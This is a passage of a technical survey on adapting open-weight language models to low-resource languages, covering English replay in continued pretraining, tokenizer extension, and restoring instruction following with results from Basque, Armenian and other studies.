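# Cross-lingual and cross-cultural fine-tuning of open-weight language models: what transfers between languages and what does not

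## What it takes to adapt a model to a new language and culture

Cross-lingual and cross-cultural fine-tuning means training an existing language model further so that it works in a language, and for a society, that its original training covered only thinly. A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further, within the terms of the licence.

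Many of these models focus heavily on English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, describes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a common starting point for adaptation, as predominantly English-focused. The target language is the one a group adapts such a model to. Success depends largely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes the model's behaviour in another. The English training has to help with the target language, and the new training should not ruin the model's English.

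### Why English training helps with Basque or Hausa

Basque has no known living relative, and Hausa shares little with English beyond the alphabet most people write it in. Adaptation still works because a model does not keep its languages separate. Each layer of the network turns every token into a new list of numbers, which is the model's internal representation of that token in its context. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) summarises a picture from several earlier studies, in which the model first maps the input from the input language into a shared space of concepts, then works on the concepts, and finally maps the result into the output language.

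They test this picture by intervening inside the network. They have the model translate the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and average its internal representations. Then they have the model translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, and overwrite its representations with the average. If the output becomes "moulin", French for "mill", the inserted representations encoded the concept without specifying a language, since French was not among the languages they came from. Such interventions do succeed, which is stronger evidence than similarity between representations. For Llama 3 8B, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) places the overlap in the middle layers, where sentences with the same meaning end up close together. However, that comparison paired English with Italian, Dutch, Japanese and Korean, all of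 which have plenty of text online.

Languages with little pretraining text share less of a model's internal representations with other languages. Körner and colleagues found that a language's alignment with the shared representation space depends on its proportion of the training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) likewise found that representations for Swahili and Telugu resemble those for English less than representations for high-resource languages do. Such resemblance is not conclusive evidence of sharing, because representations for two languages may look alike merely because the model reached the same correct answer in both.

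The evidence is mixed on whether a model that shares components across languages translates everything into English internally. Some probes (methods for reading a model's internal states) suggest that English-dominated models do. But *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) questions the probes themselves by checking whether they agree about the same internal states, and the earlier work it reviews found language-specific components alongside the shared ones. Sharing can also affect a model's English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one of eight other languages, and finds that the second language changes how a model relates English concepts to one another. Those models learned both languages from the start, so the result does not settle what later training does to a finished model, but it makes side effects on English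 unsurprising.

If this picture is right, a group adapting a model to a language that pretraining covered moderately well mainly needs to improve how the model maps that language into and out of the shared space. The model can then use what it knows about arithmetic and chemistry in that language. For a language that barely appeared in pretraining, the group must first build much of that mapping, usually with less text.

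### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced a scale of language resources from 0 to 5 that researchers still use. It sorted nearly 2,500 languages by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets each had. Unlabelled text was measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. Labelled datasets, in which people have added translations, categories or answers to the text, were counted from the catalogues of two large distributors of language data.

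| Class | What exists | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually nothing | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
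| 4 | Plain text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

A language's number of speakers is a poor predictor of its class. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba in class 2 with about 47 million first-language speakers and Polish in class 4 with 40 million. Belarusian is in class 3 with 5.1 million, while Tajik is in class 1 with 8.4 million.

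The scale still holds fairly well, at least at its ends. When *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) compared a revised version with what is available on Hugging Face, a platform for models and datasets, class 5 still had only seven languages, and most class 0 languages had nothing there. However, a single number doesn't show which resources a language lacks. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) proposes eleven dimensions instead, and Ivanova notes that Yoruba mainly lacks computational tools, whereas Thai mainly lacks digital text. The difference matters to anyone adapting a model, because plain text and labelled data are used at different stages. A class 3 language may have enough web text for further pretraining but almost no written requests with good answers.

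### The stages of adaptation

The full route from an English-heavy model to one that serves a target language has five stages.

1. Continued pretraining gives the model further next-token practice on large amounts of plain text in the target language, and improves how well it processes and writes that language.
2. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and turns a program that continues text into one that does what a user asks.
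3. Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of answers of which people or another model have marked one as better, and shifts which of its possible answers it tends to give.
4. Safety training adds harmful requests with suitable responses, and changes what the model refuses and how it refuses.
5. Testing leaves the weights alone and changes only what the developers can claim about the model, in the target language and in every other language it will serve.

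Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for the third stage, needs no separate model to score the answers. Safety training often uses the same methods as the second and third stages, so the stages differ more in purpose than in technique.

Few projects follow the list exactly. Some start from a base model, which has only been pretrained, and others from a version that its developer has already tuned to follow instructions. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, compares training with and without continued pretraining, and with instructions in English, Basque or both. Each training stage can cause forgetting, where the model loses abilities or behaviour it had before. To reduce this risk, developers commonly use replay, which means mixing text like the model's original training data into the new material.

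### Tokens, perplexity and LoRA

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the list from character sequences that are common in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word gets its own token, while a Hausa word may break into several. The same message then takes more computation in Hausa and uses more of the limited number of tokens the model can process at once. Developers who adapt the model can add tokens to the list, but they then have to train representations for them.

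Developers also count training data in tokens. According to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025), Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and a version for Southeast Asia was then trained on another 100 billion tokens of the region's languages. That is less than 0.3% of the original amount, which largely explains why groups adapt existing models instead of training their own from scratch.

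Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely options each time. Lower is better. Perplexity on Basque text should fall during continued pretraining, and a rise in perplexity on English text is an early sign of forgetting. Two cautions apply. The figure is an average per token, so it does not allow a direct comparison between models with different tokenizers. It also measures fit to a text, and a model can fit Basque newspapers well while ignoring what a user asks in Basque.

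LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning, mostly memory. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of a matrix W. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + BA, usually with a constant that scales BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, which makes 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.8% of the original. This saves memory because training has to store extra numbers for each weight it changes. A developer can later merge BA into W, or remove it to recover the original model. However, at this rank BA can change W only along 16 independent directions.

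### Who adapts models, and from which ones they start

Singapore has one of the larger public efforts. Its SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models belong to a national programme worth S$70 million, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025). The government's reason is that global models train primarily on Western or Chinese data, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. Building on existing open models lets the project keep their strengths and concentrate on what they lack. The Basque project Latxa, whose models appear in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026), applied continued pretraining to Llama 2 and later produced a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) adapts Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 3 to African languages, including Hausa and Yoruba.

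Universities and other organisations, as well as governments, are adapting models to new languages. *BYOL* (2026) lists a Kazakh model from Nazarbayev University and a Swahili one from the organisation Jacaranda Health, both with Llama in their names.

Llama has become a less common base for fine-tuning since most of these projects began. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks which base models people name when they upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face. Meta's share of new uploads peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% to 69%, and Gemma held about 10%. These figures exclude private adaptations and uploads that do not name their base, but Qwen is also far ahead in downloads. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s Qwen hits 3 billion downloads, outpacing China and US AI rivals* (2026) reports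 more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Singapore built a new SEA-LION model on Qwen in late 2025, although GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* still lists Llama among the project's four foundations.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its more recent open-weight models are named Muse. Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* reports that it supports more than 100 languages. Muse Spark Open, released that October, has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to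 Date* (2026) describes it as small enough to run on two high-end desktop computers. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, though, and about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand count are of models under 10 billion parameters.

Muse Spark Open's licence is a further obstacle. Lambert (2026) points out in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that its terms extend to derivatives and to the model's outputs, and that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy it. A team that wants to generate training data with the model faces legal uncertainty. For a small language project late in 2026, then, Qwen and Gemma are the obvious families to try first. Muse Glimmer is also plausible, but it is new and has little record in adaptation.

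Much of the research on adaptation uses Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were trained mostly on English. Findings about how much Basque or Estonian text these models need may not apply to Qwen3, which, according to TechNode, covers 119 languages and dialects.

### Four things that may or may not transfer

A developer who says a model "now supports" Hausa can mean several things. Suppose a Hausa speaker asks how much medicine to give a child. The model needs language skill to answer in correct, natural Hausa. It also needs general abilities, such as following the request and multiplying the dose per kilogram by the child's weight. These abilities do not belong to any one language, and they are the main thing developers hope to carry over from English when they adapt a model.

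Third, the model may need to know cultural facts and norms, such as the everyday name of a local remedy or the proper way to address an older person. Text in the target language carries some of this knowledge, but a language does not correspond to a single culture. There are some twenty Spanish-speaking countries, and a model can write fluent Hausa about American habits. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) gives an example of what translation misses. In Southeast Asia, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western ways.

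Safety behaviour covers what a model declines to do and how it declines. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, call a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful. Researchers have linked refusals to a pattern in a model's internal states called the refusal direction. A model's fluency in a language does not establish that this pattern works in that language. Safety can also depend on cultural knowledge. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people, a mistake that refusing criminal requests would not have prevented.

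Developers can therefore provide some of the four without the others. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, which documents a SEA-LION model from May 2026, lists tests of translation, reasoning, instruction following and cultural knowledge in Southeast Asian languages. It also warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves safety training to whoever deploys the model.

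## Continued pretraining and the share of English in the data

Computing time limits how many tokens a group can use for continued pretraining, so every English token takes the place of one in the target language. How much English to include is therefore the first decision about the data, and recent projects differ widely. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which adapts models to Portuguese, used no English in its 50 to 100 billion tokens. English makes up 20.9% of the 784 million tokens in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a third of the Chichewa and Māori mixtures in *BYOL*, and about 40% of the Hebrew mixture in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

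Most groups keep English in the training data to protect the model's existing English abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found that keeping English also matters for the target language, at least for a weak base model, although the effect does not show up in perplexity.

### Twenty per cent English or none

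Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. Its original training data contained 0.03% Indonesian and less than 0.005% each of Basque and Arabic. For Basque, they also trained Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The corpus for each language had 4.5 to 4.7 billion tokens. They trained every model once on the target language alone and once on a mixture with 20% of its tokens from English documents in the Pile, an open text collection. They updated all the weights and kept the original tokenizer.

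Each run took 10,000 steps, and at each step the model processed 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens before updating its weights:

10,000 × 256 × 4,096 ≈ 10.5 billion tokens.

A 20% share is about 2.1 billion tokens of English, which leaves 8.4 billion for Basque. Since the Basque corpus has 4.7 billion tokens, the model trained on it about 1.8 times when the mixture included English and 2.2 times when it did not.

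Continued pretraining on Basque improved Llama 2 7B less when the data contained no English. Perplexity on unseen Basque text was almost the same in the two runs, 3.35 with English and 3.58 without, down from 23.64 in the original model. But on multiple-choice questions in Basque, covering trivia, public examinations, reading and language proficiency, the model trained with English scored 34.1% and the one trained without it scored 28.9%. Guessing would give 25.6%, and the original model scored 27.4%, so training on 10.5 billion tokens of Basque alone raised the score by only 1.5 points.

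| Base model and language | Perplexity: with / without English | Task accuracy (%): original / with / without | Pattern test (%): original / with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 27.4 / 34.1 / 28.9 | 44.7 / 43.4 / 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 29.5 / 42.5 / 35.2 | 49.2 / 47.8 / 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.3 / 55.8 / 54.8 | 41.3 / 42.0 / 41.2 |
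| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 42.2 / 49.4 / 46.0 | 51.9 / 50.2 / 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.5 / 34.3 / 32.7 | 44.7 / 32.6 / 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 26.7 / 30.8 / 26.9 | 44.7 / 30.8 / 27.3 |

Training on the mixture with English gives higher task accuracy in all six rows. Perplexity is better with English in three rows and better with the other mixture in three, so a team that tracked only perplexity during training would have had no reason to prefer either.

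### A test that needs no language

Questions like these measure two abilities at once. The prompt shows the model up to five solved questions and then a new one. To answer correctly, the model needs knowledge of the material and must also infer from the examples that it should reply with a single letter. Researchers call the second ability in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights. A low score could mean that the model is weak in Basque or that it has lost the ability to follow examples.

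To separate the two, Elhady and colleagues built a test called Copain (short for contextual pattern inference) that contains no words. The model is given lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by a new list, and has to infer that the answer is the largest number. In other tasks, the answer is the smallest or median number, the only even number among odd ones, the only odd number among even ones, or the alphabetically first or last letter. Each of the seven tasks has 150 items.

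Llama 2 7B scored 44.7% before any Basque training, 43.4% after Basque training that included English data, and 20.1% after Basque training without English. Picking an item at random from each list would score about 31%. The Basque-only model scored well below that, which suggests that it often gave answers that were not on the list.

English did not always prevent the loss. In Arabic and Indonesian, Llama 2 7B dropped to about chance level even with 20% English in the mixture. The accuracy gains were also smaller in these languages, at 1.9 points for Arabic and 4.1 for Indonesian.

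### The damage comes in the first steps

The pattern scores of the two Basque runs diverge within the first few steps of training. Without English, the score falls to nearly zero, then recovers slowly and only in part. With English, it drops slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then holds steady. Task accuracy diverges later, jumping by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 in the run with English but never rising sharply in the Basque-only run.

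Elhady and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the right and wrong answer letters in the Basque questions. A good model should assign much higher perplexity to the wrong letters. With English in the training mixture, this gap appears early. Without English, the perplexity of both rises sharply in the first steps, and the gap stays small. So without English, the model's handling of exam-style prompts breaks down thousands of steps before its accuracy falls behind, while its predictions of ordinary Basque text keep improving.

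The weights also move further from their original values when the data contains no English. Elhady and colleagues measured this distance as the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged over layers. Without English, it was 7 times as large as with English at step 100 and 15 times as large at step 1,000. Their explanation is that a sudden switch of language pushes the weights far from where they started, and the model loses in-context learning in the process. Including English makes the switch less abrupt.

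The difference in how far the weights moved is surprisingly large for two runs that share four fifths of their text. In any case, a correlation between this distance and forgetting would not establish what causes the forgetting. Runs that limited the movement of the weights by other means provide better evidence.

### English at the start, averaged weights and LoRA

If the harm occurs early in training, English should be needed only then. Elhady and colleagues tested this by including English for the first 1,000 steps and leaving it out of the other 9,000. At the same 20% share, this uses about 210 million English tokens instead of 2.1 billion. Llama 2 7B then scored 35.1% in Basque, against 34.1% with English throughout. The 13B model scored 42.4% against 42.5%, and the Arabic scores were also level. Only the Indonesian score was clearly lower, at 29.1% against 30.8%. Perplexity in the target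 language was slightly lower in all four cases, presumably because the model saw more of that language. This remedy requires the fewest resources, but the study did not test the models on English benchmarks, so it does not show whether they retain their English ability after 9,000 steps without English data.

Another remedy uses no English. Every few steps, the training program replaces the weights with an average of their present and earlier values, known as an exponential moving average:

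new weights = 0.92 × weights η steps ago + 0.08 × current weights.

With η set to 1 for Basque and Indonesian and 10 for Arabic, weight averaging brought task accuracy close to that of the models trained with English. Llama 2 7B with averaged weights scored 34.9% in Basque, 33.4% in Arabic and 29.1% in Indonesian. Averaging did less well on Basque maths problems that require a written solution. The original model solved 2.4% of them, the Basque-only model 1.9%, the model with averaged weights 5.6% and the model trained with English 9.6%.

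With η = 1, the formula shrinks every update to 8% of its size, which is the same as dividing the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) by 12.5. But when Elhady and colleagues divided the learning rate by 10 in preliminary Basque-only runs, perplexity stopped at 8.29 and task accuracy at 27.4%, no better than the original model. This conflicts with the result they report for weight averaging, if the formula describes exactly what ran and the other settings were equal. A short run would be a sensible first test of weight averaging.

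LoRA is designed to limit how far a model moves from its original weights. The added matrices were fairly large here, with a rank of 512 and about 20% as many trainable parameters as the model has in total. Llama 2 7B, trained this way on Basque alone, kept most of its pattern skill (39.6%) and moved even less from its original weights than the run with English did. It also learned to predict Basque nearly as well as with full training, with a perplexity of 3.68 against 3.58. But its task accuracy in Basque barely improved, from 27.4% to 28.0%.

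Elhady and colleagues conclude that limiting the weights too tightly hinders learning. The LoRA result also complicates their main explanation, because this model had kept its in-context learning and could predict Basque text, but the Basque abilities still did not appear. Keeping in-context learning seems to be necessary but not sufficient. The result comes from only one LoRA configuration, though, and they cite earlier work in which LoRA with well-chosen settings beat full training for low-resource languages when the data contained no English.

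### A stronger base needs less English

The effect nearly disappears for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 55.8% in Basque with English in the training data and 54.8% without. Its pattern score hardly changed in either run. Elhady and colleagues report single scores without error margins, so the one-point difference may be noise. They think training only on Basque disrupted Llama 3.1 less than Llama 2 because Llama 3.1 could already model Basque reasonably well.

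This result limits how widely advice drawn from Llama 2 applies. For a current model and a language that its developers included on purpose, such as Indonesian in Qwen3, anyone adapting the model should not expect English text to raise target-language scores by five or seven points. The main reason to include English text is then to preserve the model's performance in English. For a language that barely appeared in the pretraining data, the Llama 2 results in Basque are probably still the better guide, even if the model is new.

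The pattern is not perfectly regular. Gemma 2 9B started from about the same Basque accuracy as Llama 3.1 8B but lost 3.4 points when trained without English data, and Llama 2 13B lost more than the weaker 7B version. A team would learn more by training for a few hundred steps on each mixture and scoring the results with a pattern test like Copain than by going by the name of its base model. This takes little compute because the collapse shows up almost at once.

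Nor does the study establish that 20% is the right amount. It compared 20% with nothing and tried no share in between or above.

### When old text helps with new text

In those experiments, English text took the place of Basque text and Basque accuracy still rose. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found a similar benefit outside language adaptation. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from a target domain (maths, code or instruction following) and the rest from general web text. Usually, the final stage of training contains only the target data. They mixed general text into that stage and shortened the first stage to keep the total number of tokens the same.

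The models then predicted unseen target text better, even though the data in the final stage resembled it less. Kotha and Liang calculated that the ordinary order would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to get the same result for instruction following, 1.49 times for maths and 1.09 times for code. When they ran both stages under a single learning-rate schedule, which was a stronger baseline, the figures were 2.06, 1.85 and 1.53. The benefit depended on target data being scarce in the first stage. For code, replay no longer helped once three quarters of the target data had appeared there.

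They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque. Meta has not released Llama's training data, so they used SlimPajama, an open web collection, for replay instead. Replay raised accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning by up to 2%, and the exact share of replay data mattered little across a range of values. The gain is about as large as one would expect from the Llama 3.1 row in the table above, and it comes from a different team, corpus and test.

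Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons. The first is that training is briefly unstable when the data changes. This fits the early collapse in Basque, though replay reduced the instability only slightly in their experiments. The second is that a model can overfit a small set of texts, learning their quirks along with the language, and general text counteracts this. Overfitting is plausible for a language with a few million tokens that training must repeat dozens of times, but it is less likely to explain the runs by Elhady and colleagues, which went through billions of tokens about twice.

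Replay makes sense for a small language. If a team uses all its target text anyway and adds replay until it makes up a share ρ of the training data, the number of steps is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ). Training then takes 1.25 times as many steps with 20% replay and twice as many with 50%. With 200 million tokens of target text, the extra computing time is manageable, and the team doesn't have to give up any of that text.

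### What a fixed share does not fix

A model can lose abilities during continued pretraining even when the data includes English. *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Google's Gemma 4 E4B to Armenian with 10 billion tokens, of which 20% were English web text in every run. When the rest was Armenian news and some code, the model's grammar improved slightly, but its Armenian score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, fell from 61.9% to 40.7%.

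Lowering the peak learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ brought the score back to 55.0%. At that lower rate, replacing 6% of the mixture, which had been news, with maths and science problems and their solutions raised the score to 71.6%, well above the original model. Most of the problems were Armenian translations that another model had checked by solving them again. Arakelyan and colleagues cannot yet separate the effect of the scientific content from that of the question-and-answer format, and each figure comes from a single run. Even so, a gain of 16.6 points with the same 20% of English web text strongly suggests that the content of the rest of the mixture deserves at least as much attention as the share of English.

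The lower learning rate helped here but failed in the preliminary Basque runs on Llama 2, again most likely because of the base model. Gemma 4 could already read Armenian fairly well, so training mostly had to avoid damaging its existing abilities, whereas Llama 2 still had to learn Basque.

Too much English can also do harm. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Liquid AI extended the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model and then trained it on a mostly English mixture. The model scored 27.0 on a set of English maths problems, compared with 61.8 when trained on a balanced multilingual mixture, and it began to repeat itself. Its scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not drop. Such tests measure only whether the right option gets the highest probability, so a model can score well on them even if it no longer writes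 coherently. The new vocabulary may have contributed to the collapse, so a team that leaves its tokenizer alone might not see it. The case is still a good reason to include some free-form writing when testing any mixture.

Perplexity was misleading in a different way when Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) adapted an NVIDIA model to eight Indian languages, as described in *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*. They compared four learning rates on a validation set that was mostly Indian-language text. The highest rate, 10⁻⁴, gave the lowest perplexity, but a rate ten times lower best preserved English, and the team chose it. In a separate trial with 55% English and 45% Indian-language data, scores on an Indian exam benchmark rose by 14.4 points in Kannada and 12.4 in Tamil but fell slightly in Hindi. Raising the Indian-language share to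 60% brought no overall improvement.

Some recent methods avoid fixing the share in advance. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of replay to the forgetting observed during training. *OptiMer* (2026) trains a separate copy of the model on each dataset, records how its weights change, and then searches for the best weighted sum of these changes. Each trial takes minutes, whereas a new training run would take days or weeks, and the results beat ordinary mixtures in tests of English, Japanese, Chinese, maths and code. Japanese and Chinese are well represented in most base models, though. For a language that is new to the model, this method would involve training a copy on that language alone, which is what went wrong in Basque.

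### When a larger vocabulary pays

The other choice before training is whether to keep the tokenizer or add tokens for the target language. The usual method, vocabulary extension, starts each new token from the average of the representations of the pieces the original tokenizer would split it into. Training then has to turn these averages into useful representations.

Since perplexity depends on the tokenizer, these studies use bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text in bytes (B) instead of the number of tokens:

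bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

On small training budgets, vocabulary extension has done badly when measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. Arakelyan and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma 4 model on 2 billion tokens, with and without adding Armenian tokens to its vocabulary. The original model scored 0.448 on Armenian. Training with the old tokenizer improved this to 0.387, but the models with 8,000 and 16,000 added tokens scored 0.628 and 0.651, worse than the original model before the training.

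Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, found a milder version of the same result for Nepali, and also found a fault in how tokenizers split Nepali words. Before a tokenizer assembles tokens, a fixed rule splits the text into chunks, and no token can span two chunks. In Llama 3 and Qwen3, the rule treats a run of letters as a word. Unicode classes the vowel signs of Nepali's Devanagari script as marks rather than letters, so the rule breaks a Nepali word at every vowel sign. As a result, Nepali text still needs about 2.2 times as many tokens as the same text in English, however many tokens a developer adds to the vocabulary.

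Chaudhary changed the rule so that marks stay with their letters and added 32,000 tokens, which made the tokenizer about as efficient for Nepali as for English. The repaired tokenizer uses 39% as many tokens as the original for Llama and 23% as many for Qwen, but prediction did not improve. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on a gigabyte each of Nepali and English, reached 0.471 bits per byte with the unchanged tokenizer, 0.483 with ordinary extension and 0.509 with the repaired version (lower is better). The ranking was the same for Qwen3 0.6B. Both models are very small and were trained on a small budget. Longer training narrowed the gap between the two extended versions on Llama and reversed it on Qwen, though the unchanged tokenizer stayed ahead of both throughout.

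Extending the vocabulary has worked with about a hundred times as many training tokens as the Basque study used. Smith and colleagues trained only the new token representations for 600 billion tokens, then the whole model for another 400 billion. The model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9 when they swapped the vocabulary, recovered to 43.7 after the first stage of training and reached 48.3 after the second. They estimate that, on a laptop or phone, the model writes Hindi, Vietnamese, Bengali and Thai 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as before, and English up to 9% more slowly.

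Benki and colleagues used about 1.27 trillion tokens. They cut tokens per word by 38.6% and gained 12.9 points on the Indian exam benchmark, but lost 3.4 points on MMLU in English and 9.4 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The token savings are certain, but the gains in quality may come from the extra text alone, because neither team trained a matching model with the old tokenizer.

The work is also easy to get wrong. In an early run by Benki and colleagues, English scores fell almost to chance although the training curve looked normal. The team had meant to freeze the old token representations, but weight decay, a routine setting that pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step, was still shrinking them.

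Speed is therefore the better reason to extend a vocabulary, but the gain depends on the script. *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs* (2024), which used very little target-language text, measured speed-ups of up to 4.58 times for languages in non-Latin scripts, but only 1.13 times for Japanese. It found little benefit for Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet. Hausa and Basque usually do too, so they probably have less to gain than Nepali.

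A project with a few billion tokens can get part of the saving just by choosing a base model whose tokenizer already suits the language. Arakelyan and colleagues counted 12.2 tokens per Armenian word for Llama 3.1, 5.31 for Qwen3.5 and 4.15 for Gemma 4, and chose Gemma.

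## Restoring instruction following after continued pretraining

A base model has only learned to continue text, so when it is given a question in Estonian, it may answer, but it may also add three more questions, as if it were completing a web forum. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it on conversations, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. News articles and web pages have no such turns, so continued pretraining on them improves the model's Estonian but does not train it to answer requests.

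A chat model loses some of its ability to follow instructions when it is trained further on plain text. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on recent news articles. They tested both with IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. The chat version followed 47.8% of the instructions before this training, 40.4% after 100 million tokens and 35.3% after a billion. The base version stayed at about 18%. The chat version's score on the knowledge test MMLU rose slightly, so it had not become worse at everything.

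A team can restore or preserve instruction following in three ways. It can train the adapted model on translated or synthetic instructions, start from a chat model and take steps to keep it from forgetting, or add a chat vector, which is the difference in weights between the developer's chat and base versions of the model. Many projects combine these methods.

### Translated instructions

Small languages rarely have large sets of instructions written by people, so machine translation is the obvious substitute. Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) tried it for Basque in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on a Basque corpus of about 1.5 billion tokens, with some English mixed in. Then they translated two English instruction sets, one with 9,500 curated examples and one with 518,000 generated by GPT-4. A native speaker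 graded each model's answers to the same 100 requests in Basque.

Meta's own chat version of Llama answered 6 of 100 requests correctly in Basque and 91 of the same requests correctly in English. The model adapted to Basque answered 15 correctly after training on the small set and 23 after training on the large one. Llama trained on the large set without the Basque pretraining answered 14 correctly. The differences between the Basque scores are small for a test with one grader and 100 requests, but the gap between Basque and English is clear.

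For its low-resource languages, *BYOL* also translates requests and answers from five larger languages, along with part of an English instruction set. It then merges the model trained on these translations with the original multilingual model.

### What each ingredient added in Basque

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* compared many training routes, unlike Corral and colleagues, who tested one. The researchers started from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's base model, the same model after continued pretraining on Basque, and Meta's chat model. They trained each version on different combinations of Basque text (3.5 billion tokens), English instructions and Basque instructions. Including Meta's unmodified chat model, they compared 18 models.

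Meta's Llama chat model wrote the English requests and answers used as instruction data. The Basque-adapted base model translated them into Basque, because ordinary translation systems learn mostly from single sentences and do badly with requests that contain program code. Using Llama's own output also kept a stronger model's knowledge out of the comparison. Four million English examples were available, but using one million worked better.

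The models were then tested on 27 benchmarks in Basque, English and Spanish. Over two weeks, about 1,680 Basque speakers also submitted their own requests and cast 12,890 votes on pairs of answers. The arena score in the table summarises these votes, and higher is better.

| Model | Average of Basque benchmarks (%) | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unadapted | 50.8 | 722 |
| + Basque text, English instructions | 62.3 | 1038 |
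| + Basque text, Basque instructions | 61.5 | 1050 |
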